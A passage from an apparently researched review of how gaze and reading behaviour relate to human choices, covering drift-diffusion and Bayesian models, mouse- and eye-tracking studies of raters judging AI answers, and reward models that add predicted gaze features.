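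The researchers then built a model in which gaze has no influence on the decision. Once the simulated person has decided, the eyes move to the chosen food and stay there until the hand presses the key. Eyes usually move faster than hands, so the last look tends to fall on the chosen food. Averaged over many trials, these abrupt shifts produce a smooth rise like the gaze cascade. The researchers fitted the model only to choices and response times, so it predicted the cascade without being fitted to gaze data.

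The likelihood of looking at the chosen food also kept rising for 200 milliseconds after the key press, as the model predicts. But the rejected food usually disappeared at the key press, leaving only one food to look at, which weakens this evidence for the model. Simion and Shimojo found that the bias toward the chosen face fell after the choice when both faces remained on the screen.

The longer people looked at one food than at the other, the more likely they were to choose it, but this relationship was stronger in the data than in the model. In trials with only two or three looks, people who looked longer at the first food were also more likely to choose it, which the model does not reproduce. Gaze and choice are therefore connected before the decision is complete, perhaps because looking affects preference or because an early preference keeps people looking. The model also can't easily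 explain the 7.5-second bias in Simion and Shimojo's small-window experiment.

Zylberberg and colleagues conclude that gaze before the response probably reflects both the decision and its aftermath, which seems the most reasonable explanation when people look freely. But when experimenters controlled viewing time, participants preferred the longer-shown face 57% of the time, and an account in which the eyes merely follow the decision can't explain that result. The cascade and the effect of imposed viewing may have different causes.

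Memory is one candidate for the second cause. In *Dynamic attribute activation explains gaze biases in choice*, Yang and Bhatia (2026) propose that looking at an option brings its attributes to mind, and that these then influence the decision. On this view, the effect of a longer look would depend on which attributes it brings to mind.

### Prompting people to choose at a particular moment

Some experimenters have tried to influence choices by controlling when people answer instead of how long they see each option. In *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze*, Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues (2015) played participants statements such as "Murder is sometimes justifiable" and then showed two possible answers, here "sometimes justifiable" and "never justifiable". The computer had secretly picked one answer as the target. Once a participant had looked at the target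 for at least 750 milliseconds and at the other answer for at least 250, both answers vanished and the participant had to choose. If this did not happen within three seconds, the participant was prompted to choose anyway.

The 20 participants chose the target in 58.2% of trials. In another experiment, 21 different participants could also answer before the prompt, and they chose the target in 55.4% of the trials in which they waited for it. Participants had not noticed that their gaze controlled the timing. Pärnamets and colleagues concluded that gaze both reflects and influences moral decisions.

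Newell and Le Pelley (2018) objected that these percentages leave out the trials that ran to three seconds. Someone who already favours the other answer may barely glance at the target, so the trial times out and is excluded. The remaining trials then over-represent people who preferred the target from the start.

This can produce a large apparent effect even if the prompt changes nothing. Suppose that participants favour the target in 50 of 100 trials and the other answer in the rest, and that they always choose the answer they favour. All 50 trials in which they favour the target meet the viewing rule, but 20 of the other 50 time out. Participants then choose the target in 50 of the 80 remaining trials, or 62.5%, compared with 50% of all 100 trials.

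When Newell and Le Pelley included the time-outs in their replication, the effect on moral judgments disappeared. They found an effect on some perceptual judgments. Pärnamets and colleagues had reported that their effect survived the same check. Falandays and Spivey (2020), in *Biasing Moral Decisions Using Eye Movements*, suggested that Newell and Le Pelley's participants might have held firmer opinions because the questions had been written for people in another country. They ran a preregistered replication with 56 students, using 36 moral questions on which a similar group had split almost evenly.

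| Moral questions in Falandays and Spivey's replication | Chose the target |
|---|---|
| Trials that met the viewing rule | 62.7% |
| Trials that timed out (about 24% of the total) | 20.2% |
| All trials | 52.3% |

The 20.2% confirms that time-outs are far from a random sample. Leaving them out raises the effect from 2.3 to 12.7 percentage points. Even the smaller effect is uncertain. It was significant in a simple test of participants' averages (P = 0.007, one-sided), but not when Falandays and Spivey allowed for differences between questions as well as between people (P = 0.087). They regard their results as consistent with the original finding and attribute the weaker result to low statistical power, but the data are consistent with either a small effect or no effect.

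Even an effect that survived every such check would not show that looking creates a preference. While people deliberate, they may lean toward one option and then the other, and their eyes may follow. If a computer interrupts them after they have looked mostly at the target, it will tend to catch them while they lean toward it. The timing of the question would then change the answer, even if gaze had no influence on what they thought. Falandays and Spivey describe the mechanism similarly, as interrupting people before they can change their minds.

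### How large the effect could be

Bhatnagar and Orquin's conference paper, *A Meta-Analysis On the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice* (2020), pooled 18 published and unpublished articles on experiments that manipulate attention while people choose between two options. On average, people chose the option favoured by the manipulation 53.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 52.4% to 54.3%). The 2022 journal version, published under the same title, separates the studies by method.

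| What the experimenters controlled | Chose the favoured option | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Total viewing time | 54.1% | 52.3 to 56.0% |
| Which option people looked at last | 53.2% | 51.8 to 54.7% |
| Which option people looked at first | 50.7% | 49.7 to 51.6% |

Bhatnagar and Orquin found signs of slight publication bias, with positive results somewhat more likely to be published. Correcting for it made the effects a little smaller. If the estimate for the last look includes gaze-timed prompts analysed without their time-outs, it is less certain than its interval suggests.

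The viewing-time figure, 54.1%, is the best available estimate of how much imposed looking changes a choice. In the Bradley-Terry model, it corresponds to a score difference of log(0.541/0.459), or about 0.16, which is less than half the 0.36 implied by the original Caltech result. If raters were otherwise evenly divided, an advantage of this size would change about four labels in a hundred. An answer that they would otherwise choose 69% of the time would win about 72% of the time, and one at 95% would rise to just under 96%.

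These estimates come from preferences, mostly between simple things that people can take in quickly. The effect may be smaller still for judgments of fact, as the roundness results suggest, though Newell and Le Pelley's results for perceptual judgments are a reason not to assume it is zero. Raters' own viewing times are also likely to be less uneven than the ones experimenters impose. Page layout most directly influences which answer a rater looks at first, and the pooled effect of looking at an answer first is indistinguishable from zero, with an upper limit of 51.6%. If a set of labels shows a much stronger preference for one side of the screen, a difference in looking time is unlikely to be the whole cause.

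## How unequal attention can tip a choice: a model with numbers

Experiments that control viewing time give an average effect across many pairs of options, but they don't show how much a particular imbalance in looking should matter for a particular pair. The attentional drift-diffusion model gives a figure for this. Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010) developed the model in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice* to explain choices between snacks.

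They tested it on 39 Caltech students who had not eaten for three hours. Each student rated 70 snacks from −10 to 10 by how much they wanted to eat them. The researchers left out the snacks with negative ratings, and each student then made 100 choices between pairs of the rest while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. At the end, each student ate the snack they had chosen in one randomly selected trial.

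### Two limits and a discount

In an ordinary drift-diffusion model, a person decides by adding up small, noisy pieces of evidence. The running total starts at zero, rises with evidence for the left option and falls with evidence for the right one. The person chooses left if the total reaches +1 and right if it reaches −1. The drift is the total's average change per millisecond. A larger difference in value between the options gives a larger drift, so easy choices are faster and more consistent.

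Krajbich and colleagues made the drift depend on where the person is looking, by giving less weight to the other option. Write rL and rR for the values of the left and right options, and θ (theta) for the weight of the option the person isn't looking at, between 0 and 1. Then

drift while looking left = d(rL − θrR)

drift while looking right = d(θrL − rR)

where d sets the speed. Each millisecond also adds a random amount with a standard deviation of σ (sigma). If θ is 1, looking makes no difference and the model becomes the ordinary one. If θ is 0, the other option counts for nothing. The limits of +1 and −1 are only a choice of units. As Tavares, Perona and Rangel (2017) explain in *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making*, multiplying the limits, d and σ by the same number leaves the predictions unchanged.

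The model takes where people look as given. The first look goes left with a fixed probability, later looks alternate between the two options, and their lengths come from the eye-tracking data. Looks are longer when the choice is harder, but neither their order nor their length depends on which option is better.

The best fit to the students' choices and response times was d = 0.0002 per millisecond, σ = 0.02 and θ = 0.3, a discount of 70%. The estimate of θ is not very precise. The researchers tried values only in steps of 0.1, and the fit was only slightly better than with no discount (a log-likelihood of −3,704 compared with −3,708, P = 0.008). When they fitted θ separately for each student, it averaged 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.3.

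### A worked example

Suppose both options are worth 5. While the person looks left, the drift is d(5 − 0.3 × 5), or 3.5d, which is 0.0007 per millisecond. While the person looks right, it is −3.5d. A 400-millisecond look therefore moves the total by an average of 0.28 toward the option the person is looking at. Over the same time, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4, so one look seldom decides the choice.

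If the person divides the time equally, the two drifts cancel out and each option wins half the time. If 55% of the looking goes to the left, the average drift is

0.55 × 3.5d − 0.45 × 3.5d = 0.35d

When looking is equal, a one-point difference in value produces an average drift of 0.65d, because the average of 1 and 0.3 is 0.65. The extra looking is therefore equivalent to a difference in value of 0.35/0.65, or about 0.54 points on the students' rating scale.

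For a constant drift m, the probability of reaching the upper limit first is

P(left chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2m/σ²))

Here m is 0.35 × 0.0002 = 0.00007 and σ² is 0.0004. So 2m/σ² is 0.35, and the left option wins about 59% of the time. This formula has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, with 2m/σ² as the score difference. If θ were 0.52, the individual average, instead of 0.3, the left option would win 56% of the time.

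Using the average drift is an approximation. In the full model, the total moves toward one limit and then the other, and the decision can end in the middle of a look. Eum, Gonzalez and Rangel (2026) note in *Attention and range-normalized sequential integration in aversive value-based choices* that the likelihood then has no exact formula, so they calculate it numerically. The average works well when looking starts equally often on each side and looks are short compared with the decision, which lasts about 2.5 seconds in this example.

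The 59% happens to match the original Caltech result for faces, but the Caltech researchers showed one face for 75% of the viewing time, not 55%. With a 75% share, the model predicts the longer-viewed option would win 85% of the time. To bring this down to 59%, θ would have to be about 0.85. The comparison is rough because faces don't come with snack ratings, but the discrepancy is large. In *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, Zylberberg and colleagues also point out that the small effects of imposed looking are hard to reconcile with a 70% discount. They suggest that the model treats some looks that follow a decision as if they had caused it. The 59% in the worked example is therefore probably too high.

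### Close pairs and good pairs

The same calculation works for any pair. If p is the share of looking that goes to the left option and v is the average value of the two options, then with θ = 0.3

average drift = d[0.65(rL − rR) + 0.7(2p − 1)v]

The first part reflects the difference in value, and the second the imbalance in looking. The table shows what happens when the left option gets 55% of the looking.

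| Value of left and right options | Left chosen, equal looking | Left chosen, 55% of looking on the left |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 50% | 59% |
| 5.5 and 4.5 | 66% | 73% |
| 7 and 3 | 93% | 95% |
| 2 and 2 | 50% | 53% |
| 8 and 8 | 50% | 64% |

The first three rows show that unequal looking matters most for close pairs. Almost any model of a small bias predicts this, so we wouldn't learn much about attention by confirming it. The last two rows are a better test. Looking multiplies value in this model, so the same imbalance changes the score difference four times as much when both options are worth 8 as when both are worth 2.

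This prediction fails when people look freely. Zylberberg and colleagues found this for the last look before a choice, and Ting and Gluth (2025) report a similar result in *High overall values mitigate gaze-related effects in perceptual and preferential choices*.

Looking may instead add a fixed bonus, whatever the options are worth. The drift is then d(rL − rR) plus the bonus while the person looks left, and minus the bonus while the person looks right. This would be simpler to handle in comparison labels, because one position term in the Bradley-Terry model could represent a fixed bonus for the answer that gets more attention. If attention multiplies value, the position term would have to be larger for pairs of good answers than for pairs of poor ones. But when Zylberberg and colleagues fitted the additive model to the original snack data, it wrongly predicted a larger gaze bias when people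 chose the snack they had rated lower, as the multiplicative model does.

Losses are another way to tell the two ideas apart. If both options are worth −5, the drift while looking left is d(−5 + 1.5), or −3.5d, so looking at an option should push people away from it. Eum and colleagues tested this in two experiments, with 72 and 50 participants, who chose between gambles that could only win money or only lose it. Participants favoured the gamble they had looked at longer by about the same amount for gains and for losses.

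This rules out the original model for choices of this kind, but not every model in which attention multiplies value. Eum and colleagues propose that people measure each option from the worst one available, so that a small loss has a positive value. In their combined model, which has both a discount and a bonus, θ is between 0.72 and 0.83, a much smaller discount than 70%. The bonus was about as large as the effect of a typical difference in value when the gambles appeared as fields of coloured dots, but much smaller when they appeared as numbers. The way attention affects choice may therefore depend on how people learn what the options are worth.

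In all of these comparisons, participants controlled their own gaze. In *Attention Biases Preferential Choice by Enhancing an Option's Value* (2023), Pleskac, Yu and colleagues manipulated attention instead. In their first experiment, 61 people chose between two flickering fields of dots after a red dot flashed briefly at the side of the screen or in the centre. Some participants treated the dots as rewards and chose the field they wanted, while others judged which field had more dots on average. Attention affected choices more when the dots were rewards, and a second experiment that controlled viewing time gave the same result. Since both groups saw the same kind of display, the difference suggests that attention affects value as well as what people see.

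### Looking as a way of learning

Bayesian models instead assume that people don't know exactly what an option is worth and that looking at it helps them find out. People begin with an expectation, collect noisy samples of the option's value and combine the two into an estimate. The more samples they collect, the less the expectation affects the estimate.

Suppose the starting expectation carries as much weight as four samples, and both options are really worth 5. A person samples the left option six times and the right option four times. On average, the estimate for the left option then moves 6/10 of the way from the starting expectation to 5, and the estimate for the right option moves 4/8 of the way.

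| Starting expectation | Average estimate for left (six samples) | Average estimate for right (four samples) | Favoured option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | Left |
| 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | Neither |
| 7 | 5.8 | 6.0 | Right |

Looking longer therefore helps an option that is better than expected and hurts one that is worse. Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths (2021), in *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling*, used this approach to calculate where people should look if each sample carries a penalty. They found it best to sample options that seem good but whose value is still uncertain. Their model therefore explains gaze as well as choice, unlike the attentional drift-diffusion model. Jang and colleagues (2021) built a related model in which attention improves the quality of the evidence instead of its quantity. To explain why people usually favour what they look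 at longer, both models have to assume that people underestimate the options at first, as in the top row of the table.

In *Considering What We Know and What We Don't Know*, Frömer, Callaway and colleagues (2025) tested the Bayesian idea by controlling viewing time. Two consumer products alternated on the screen until the participant chose one or five seconds had passed. One product appeared for about 500 milliseconds at a time and the other for about 200. In two experiments, with 30 and 31 participants, longer viewing made people more likely to choose a product when both were attractive and less likely when both were unattractive. Overall, longer viewing had no reliable effect on choice.

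Eum and colleagues did not find this reversal with losses. Frömer and colleagues suggest that people who can look where they want spend more time on the option they already think is best, which could hide a reversal. Eum and colleagues argue that showing options one at a time encourages people to evaluate each separately instead of comparing them. Raters usually see both answers and look freely, so their situation is closer to the experiments with gambles. But Frömer and colleagues' experiments are better evidence of what looking causes, because participants could not decide how long to look. These experiments also suggest that an average effect near zero could hide opposite effects on good and poor pairs.

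Another possibility is that people dislike uncertainty and prefer whatever they know more about, an idea that Frömer and colleagues associate with Li and Ma (*An uncertainty-based model of the effects of fixation on choice*). On its own, this preference would make longer viewing help poor options as well as good ones, but Frömer and colleagues did not find that.

The Bayesian models don't fit all the data on free looking either. Zylberberg and colleagues found that Callaway and colleagues' model, like the original one, wrongly predicts a stronger link between gaze and choice for high-value pairs. For decisions lasting about 1.5 seconds, Jang and colleagues' model even predicts that people tend to choose the option they looked at less.

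### First looks and middle positions

In an experiment by Krajbich and colleagues, students looked at the left snack first in 74% of trials. The researchers had assigned the snacks to sides at random, and the first look was no more likely to land on the better one. Students who looked left first more often also chose the left snack more often (a correlation of 0.38). The model predicts this, but the correlation can't show that the first look caused the choice, since some students might favour the left both when looking and when choosing.

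In the worked example, suppose that looks alternate between the two options, that each lasts 400 milliseconds, and that the first is always to the left. The left option then wins about 57% of the time, because some decisions end before the right option has been looked at for as long. But if the first look lasts only half as long as the later ones, the advantage almost disappears. The students' first looks were shorter than their middle ones. The first look may therefore have little effect even if the model is right, which would fit the pooled estimate of 50.7% from experiments that controlled the first look.

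Frömer and colleagues controlled which product appeared first and found that people were somewhat more likely to choose it. This advantage shrank as decisions took longer. If the same is true of raters, the order in which they see two answers should matter most when they decide quickly.

People who look more at one side don't always choose it more often. In Eum and colleagues' second experiment, participants started each trial by looking at a cross on the left, in the centre or on the right. They spent more time looking at the right-hand gamble but showed no preference for it. *Urgency Promotes Affective Disengagement* reports a similar result for abstract images: cues drew people's gaze to one side without making them more likely to choose it.

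Krajbich and colleagues suggest that reading from left to right helps explain why the top left of a shelf or computer screen is more valuable than other places. But they always showed snacks side by side, so their data can't show whether the top has an advantage. In *Shining in the Center*, the best-known study of middle positions, Atalay, Bodur and Rasolofoarison (2012) found that shoppers looked more at products in the middle of a row and chose them more often. Shoppers tended to look at the middle first and again just before choosing, but only the later looking was related to their choice. A page with two answers has no middle option, so this effect matters only when raters compare three or more.

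### From snacks to long answers

The model treats both values as known from the start because a student can recognise a chocolate bar at a glance and has already rated it. But a rater who opens a new pair of answers knows almost nothing about either before reading them.

The snack parameters give absurd results for text. Suppose both answers are worth 5 and the rater reads the left one first. The drift stays at 3.5d while the rater reads it, and the total reaches a limit after about 1.3 seconds on average. In the model, the rater would choose the first answer 97% of the time, before reading more than a sentence or two. For text, the evidence would have to build up much more slowly, or the comparison would have to start only after the rater had read both answers.

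Some models deal with part of this problem. *Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice*, a study of choices about sharing money, gave no weight to amounts that a participant had not yet looked at. An unread answer could be treated the same way. In *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex*, a brain-imaging experiment by Shevlin, Gwinn and colleagues (2026), participants learned the value of two food lotteries gradually during a long decision. This is closer to reading than a choice between familiar snacks is. Participants were still more likely to choose the lottery they had looked at more, so the link between gaze and choice doesn't require values known in advance.

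Length can also tip the choice. If one answer is twice as long as the other and the rater reads both at the same speed, the longer one gets two thirds of the looking time. If both are worth 5, the averaging formula predicts that the rater will choose the longer one 76% of the time, just because it takes longer to read. Raters may well prefer longer answers, but possibly because they contain more information or seem more thorough.

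The value of an answer can also fall as the rater reads. If a second look reveals a factual error, more attention makes the rater less likely to choose that answer. The Bayesian models allow for this, while the original model gives each option a fixed value. Value also depends on the instructions. Sepulveda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value* that attention strengthens whatever evidence is relevant to the question. For a rater, the question might be how accurate an answer is rather than how much they like it.

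The attentional drift-diffusion model needs a value scale with a meaningful zero. Adding ten points to both answers' scores leaves a Bradley-Terry prediction unchanged, but in this model it greatly increases the effect of unequal looking. A snack rated zero is one that a person neither wants nor wants to avoid, but chatbot answers have no obvious zero point. Without one, we can't use the model to calculate the size of the bias for a pair of answers, even if we know exactly how long the rater looked at each.

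## What recordings of raters' reading show, and what reward models gain from them

Most of the evidence so far comes from people choosing between faces, snacks or gambles, but a few researchers have now recorded how people read AI answers before choosing between them. In the largest of these studies, raters went back more often to the answer they chose and left more of the other one unread. How raters read therefore predicts their choice, much as gaze does when people choose between faces. These recordings can't show whether rereading an answer makes a rater prefer it.

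### Reading with the mouse

Tracking someone's eyes word by word takes a laboratory eye tracker, because webcams are usually too imprecise. To record raters working at home, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, used the mouse instead. Their page blurs all the text except the part under the pointer, so raters have to move the mouse along the lines to read. Simion and Shimojo similarly let people see faces only through a small window. A program adds up the time the pointer spends on each word, ignoring stops shorter than 160 milliseconds (too short for reading a word) or longer than four seconds (when the rater has probably stopped reading).

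The PreferRead dataset contains 1,000 pairs of answers from the "helpful" part of a public preference dataset by Anthropic. The researchers recruited 300 native English speakers online. Each judged ten pairs, and each pair went to three raters. The page showed a prompt and two answers, placed left and right at random. Raters chose the more helpful answer, then picked a reason from a short list. The answers averaged between 130 and 142 words.

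In earlier tests, Wilcox and colleagues (2024) found that mouse-tracked reading reproduces the skipping and backward jumps of normal reading, and detects differences between texts about as well as an eye tracker. But psychologists had mostly used the method with one or two sentences. In the PreferRead pilot, 20 of 68 raters commented on the mouse. Eight liked it and seven complained, mainly that it slowed them down. Going back to an answer takes more effort with a mouse than with the eyes, and the blur prevents a quick glance at the other side of the page. Raters therefore probably go back less often and more deliberately than they would on a normal page.

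Without the blur, the pointer can be a poor indicator of where people look. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded mouse movements and used webcams to track gaze while 59 online workers asked chatbots questions and judged the answers. Pointer and gaze were only weakly correlated for short answers but strongly correlated for longer ones, which the workers had to scroll.

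### What raters read again and what they skip

De Langis and colleagues divided each page into the prompt and the two answers. They counted a part as re-read if the rater left it for another part and came back, and they ignored visits shorter than a second. Raters re-read something in 54% of trials.

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Raters re-read it | 38.4% of trials | 25.4% of trials |
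| Average number of words skipped | 15.6 | 21.7 |

Raters re-read the prompt in 26.1% of trials. Of those who re-read anything, 74.0% returned to the chosen answer last, which the researchers interpret as a final check before submitting. Raters chose the first and second answers about equally often, so a general preference for one position can't explain these differences.

The skipped words were mostly near the end of an answer. Raters skipped more of the rejected answers even though these were slightly shorter on average, so length doesn't explain the difference. The absolute number of skipped words is harder to interpret. Raters spent at least 160 milliseconds on only 55% of the words, which would leave about 60 words of a typical answer below that threshold. The skipped-word count must therefore use a stricter definition. Some gaps are also normal, because people barely pause on words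 like "a" and "the".

For users of the labels, the skipping may matter more than the re-reading, because a label may compare all of one answer with only the first part of the other. The label may then not reflect a good ending after a bad start, or an answer's worst error if it comes in the last paragraph. De Langis and colleagues advise encouraging raters to finish both answers, though they found no sign that raters who covered fewer words disagreed more.

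The researchers used a language model to measure how similar the two answers were in meaning, and found no correlation with re-reading. This doesn't rule out more re-reading when the choice is harder, because answers with similar meanings can differ in quality. If two answers are almost identical except that one gives the wrong dose of a medicine, a rater who notices this will find the choice easy.

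### Why recordings can't show what caused the choice

All three explanations of the gaze bias can account for these results. If looking increases liking and liking attracts gaze, raters should keep returning to the answer they will choose. If people look at whatever best fits the question, raters should study the more helpful answer and stop reading the other. If people look at their choice after deciding, many raters should end on the chosen answer, as 74.0% of the re-readers did.

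This last result is harder to interpret if raters choose by clicking on an answer or a button beside it, because they have to move the pointer there anyway. The one-second minimum excludes quick passes, but not a pointer that rests on the answer while the rater hesitates.

Skipping can be consistent with the third explanation even though it happens while raters are still reading, because a rater who has read one answer in full may decide halfway through the other and stop. It would help to know which answer each rater read first, since someone who abandons the first answer before seeing the second can't yet have compared them. Onuma and colleagues found that order mattered with faces. People looked longer at a face they went on to choose only if it was the second one they saw. De Langis and colleagues report skipping for both reading orders combined.

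A rough calculation from the re-reading rates suggests that when raters re-read only one answer, it was the chosen one about 65% of the time. The rates for the two answers add up to 63.8%, but raters re-read something in only 54% of trials, so they must have re-read both answers in at least 9.8%. If they re-read both in exactly 9.8%, they re-read only the chosen answer in 28.6% of trials and only the rejected one in 15.6%. If they re-read both more often, the 65% figure would be higher.

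Two groups of raters could produce the same re-reading rates for different reasons. Raters in the first group decide after one reading, and re-reading never changes their minds. About 65% of those who re-read one answer go back to the one they chose, and the rest go back to the other. Raters in the second group re-read one of the two answers at random, and re-reading raises its chance of being chosen from 50% to 65%. Recording more raters would not distinguish the two groups.

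Evidence from outside the recordings makes the second group less plausible. In the experiments that Bhatnagar and Orquin pooled, where viewing time was controlled, people chose the option they were made to view longer 54.1% of the time, far below 65%. Most of the difference in re-reading therefore probably comes from raters returning to an answer they already favour. The comparison is rough, because most of those experiments used options that people can take in quickly.

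Researchers could also use the blurred page to test experimentally whether re-reading changes choices. Once a rater has read both answers, the program could pick one at random and reveal it again before the rater chooses. If raters chose the repeated answer more than half the time, re-reading would have changed some choices. Researchers would have to analyze every trial, even those in which the rater ignored the repeated text, to avoid the selection problem that Newell and Le Pelley found in the experiments with gaze-timed prompts.

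### Switching between answers as a sign of doubt

PreferRead's raters did not agree very well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). De Langis and colleagues found that re-reading was more common when raters agreed, while looping, or going back and forth between the two answers, was more common when they disagreed. Raters who disagreed also read more slowly (338 vs. 315 milliseconds per word) and moved between parts of the page slightly more often (2.56 vs. 2.42 times).

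A plausible explanation is that raters return to an answer once when they are being careful and switch repeatedly when they are unsure. The difficulty of the pair could also explain the repeated switching, even if the raters themselves don't differ, since raters are more likely to switch and to disagree when two answers are close in quality.

The associations are too weak to identify individual bad labels. Three raters for each of 1,000 pairs give about 3,000 comparisons between raters. At that sample size, the reported chi-square values of 11.25 for re-reading and 9.42 for looping correspond to correlations of only about 0.06. The tests also treat the comparisons as independent, although each rater appears in many of them, so the P values (0.001 and 0.002) are probably too small. The paper also defines a loop inconsistently, as at least one trip back and forth in one passage and at least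 two in another.

An eye-tracking experiment with AI-generated images also links frequent switching to low confidence. Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, showed 30 people a text prompt with two images side by side. The participants made 1,800 choices in total and rated their confidence after each. They switched between the images 0.38 times a second when their confidence was low and 0.31 times when it was high. Using only the number of switches, the researchers could tell high-confidence choices from the rest 66% of the time, compared with 55% for always guessing the more common category. They suggest giving uncertain labels less weight in training or sending them for a second review.

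### What eye trackers add

Papadopoulos and colleagues also found a gaze cascade. Participants took 11 seconds on average to choose, and for most of that time they divided their gaze about evenly between the images. Their gaze shifted toward the image they were about to choose only in the last second or so, and that image's share reached about 80% at the key press. The last fixation alone predicted 76% of choices. A model that used all the other measures was right 68% of the time, and the first fixation predicted choices no better than chance.

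Over a whole trial, people looked at the chosen image for 2.30 seconds and the other for 2.13, a split of 52% to 48%. The Caltech experiments that changed people's choices used a split of 75% to 25%. Even if looking at an image affects how much people like it, the effect should be small when they look freely, because they divide their time almost evenly.

With text, the first results seem to show the opposite. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, tracked the eyes of 24 people with at least a master's degree as they judged pairs of answers from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations rated by volunteers. The participants spent slightly more time per word (about 0.2 standard deviations) on the rejected answers than on the chosen ones. Word length doesn't explain this, because the chosen answers had longer words on average, which should have made them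 slower to read.

Chosen answers in this dataset were longer, so raters could spend less time per word on them but more time overall. For example, a rater who spends 0.25 seconds on each word of a 65-word chosen answer and 0.28 seconds on each word of a 50-word rejected answer spends 16.3 seconds on the first and 14 on the second. Awkward or confusing writing could slow readers down and also make an answer worse.

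A more serious problem is that Lopez-Cardona and colleagues took the "chosen" labels from the original volunteers, not from their own participants. The two groups' choices matched only 58% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The results therefore show how people read answers that other people preferred, which is not the same as gaze bias. Participants also saw the two answers one after the other on separate screens, so they could not look back and forth between them.

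Chang and colleagues showed answers side by side. Readers concentrated on the opening words of the right answer, but on the end of the first line and the start of the next few in the left answer, which they also read faster. This suggests that layout affects gaze, but it doesn't show any effect on choices. The end of a line on the left and the start of a line on the right are both near the middle of the screen, so a webcam tracker that places gaze too close to the centre could have caused part of the difference.

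### Reward models that take gaze as an input

The best-known attempt to improve reward models using reading behaviour is GazeReward, which Lopez-Cardona and colleagues introduced in *Seeing Eye to AI*. It uses a separate model, trained on eye-tracking data, to predict how long people would look at each token (a word or part of a word) in the prompt and the answer, rather than using recordings of raters. One of the two predictors the researchers tried also estimates other measures, such as the number of fixations.

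A small neural network turns these predictions into vectors, lists of numbers of the same length as the ones the reward model uses to represent text. Suppose an answer has three tokens with text vectors t1, t2 and t3 and gaze vectors g1, g2 and g3. GazeReward can combine them in two ways:

- GazeConcat puts the gaze vectors before the text, with a marker at each end of the gaze part, so the reward model receives g1, g2, g3, t1, t2, t3.
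- GazeAdd adds each gaze vector to the matching text vector, so the reward model receives t1 + g1, t2 + g2, t3 + g3.

Training then uses the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The researchers tested the method on OpenAssistant and on HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer labelled as better.

| Dataset | Starting model | Text only | Best version with gaze |
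|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Llama 3 8B | 65.5% | 71.5% |
| OpenAssistant | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9% | 70.2% |
| OpenAssistant | Mistral 7B | 66.3% | 71.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 62.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 54.7% | 62.3% |
| HelpSteer2 | Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 58.7% |

The improvement appears with every starting model, but the last column somewhat overstates it because it shows only the best of three or six versions. The test sets are also small. OpenAssistant's has 416 pairs, so a gain of six points is about 25 pairs.

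The text-only models are also weak, and on HelpSteer2 they barely beat guessing. On RewardBench, the three text-only models scored between 41% and 51%, and the best gaze versions scored between 58% and 61%. Wang and colleagues' much larger reward model scored over 90%. Gaze features may help a small model trained on about 6,000 pairs but add nothing to a strong one. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues leave larger models and datasets to future work.

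There is also a limit to what predicted gaze can contribute. If G stands for the predicted gaze, then G is calculated entirely from the text, and

P(label | text, G) = P(label | text)

A reward model that made perfect use of the text would gain nothing from G, so the predictions can only help an imperfect model, perhaps by marking rare or difficult words. That may be useful, but it is general knowledge about reading and includes nothing about the rater who made the choice.

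Shuffling the predicted gaze values, so that each answer gets those of another answer, would test whether the values themselves help. If accuracy stays the same, the improvement must come from something else, such as the added trainable parts. *Seeing Eye to AI* doesn't report this test, but *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) describes one for a model that answers questions about images. Shuffling recorded gaze between training examples left accuracy almost unchanged (55.8% compared with 55.9%), although the model's match with human gaze fell from 1.04 to 0.01 on the measure used. The task is different, but the result shows that accuracy alone isn't enough to tell whether a model has learned anything from gaze.

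### Spreading reading time over neighbouring words

GazeReward assigns all of a word's reading time to that word. But readers also take in letters on either side of the point they are looking at. In English, this region extends about three or four letters to the left and 14 or 15 to the right. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, therefore spread each token's predicted reading time over its neighbours. The researchers, at the Korean university KAIST, give a token at distance k from the original one the weight

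exp(−k² / (2σ²))

where σ (sigma) sets the width of the spread and can differ between left and right. They then scale the weights so that the total reading time stays the same. The reward model learns both values of σ during training.

In one setting, the learned values averaged 0.80 on the left and 3.47 on the right. With these values, if a token has a predicted reading time of 300 milliseconds, about 56 milliseconds stay with that token, 28 go to tokens on its left and 216 go to tokens on its right.

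The next table gives average accuracy over six training runs that differed only in their random starting point, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Dataset and method | Starting model | GazeReward without spreading | With spreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, GazeConcat | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 68.4% ± 3.9 | 74.7% ± 1.6 |
| OpenAssistant, GazeConcat | Llama 3 8B | 69.2% ± 4.9 | 74.8% ± 1.3 |
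| OpenAssistant, GazeAdd | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 70.3% ± 1.3 | 71.9% ± 1.2 |
| OpenAssistant, GazeAdd | Llama 3 8B | 69.3% ± 0.8 | 71.2% ± 1.2 |
| HelpSteer2, GazeConcat | Llama 3 8B | 59.5% ± 3.7 | 62.6% ± 1.7 |
| UltraFeedback, GazeConcat | Llama 3 8B | 65.7% ± 2.1 | 74.2% ± 0.5 |

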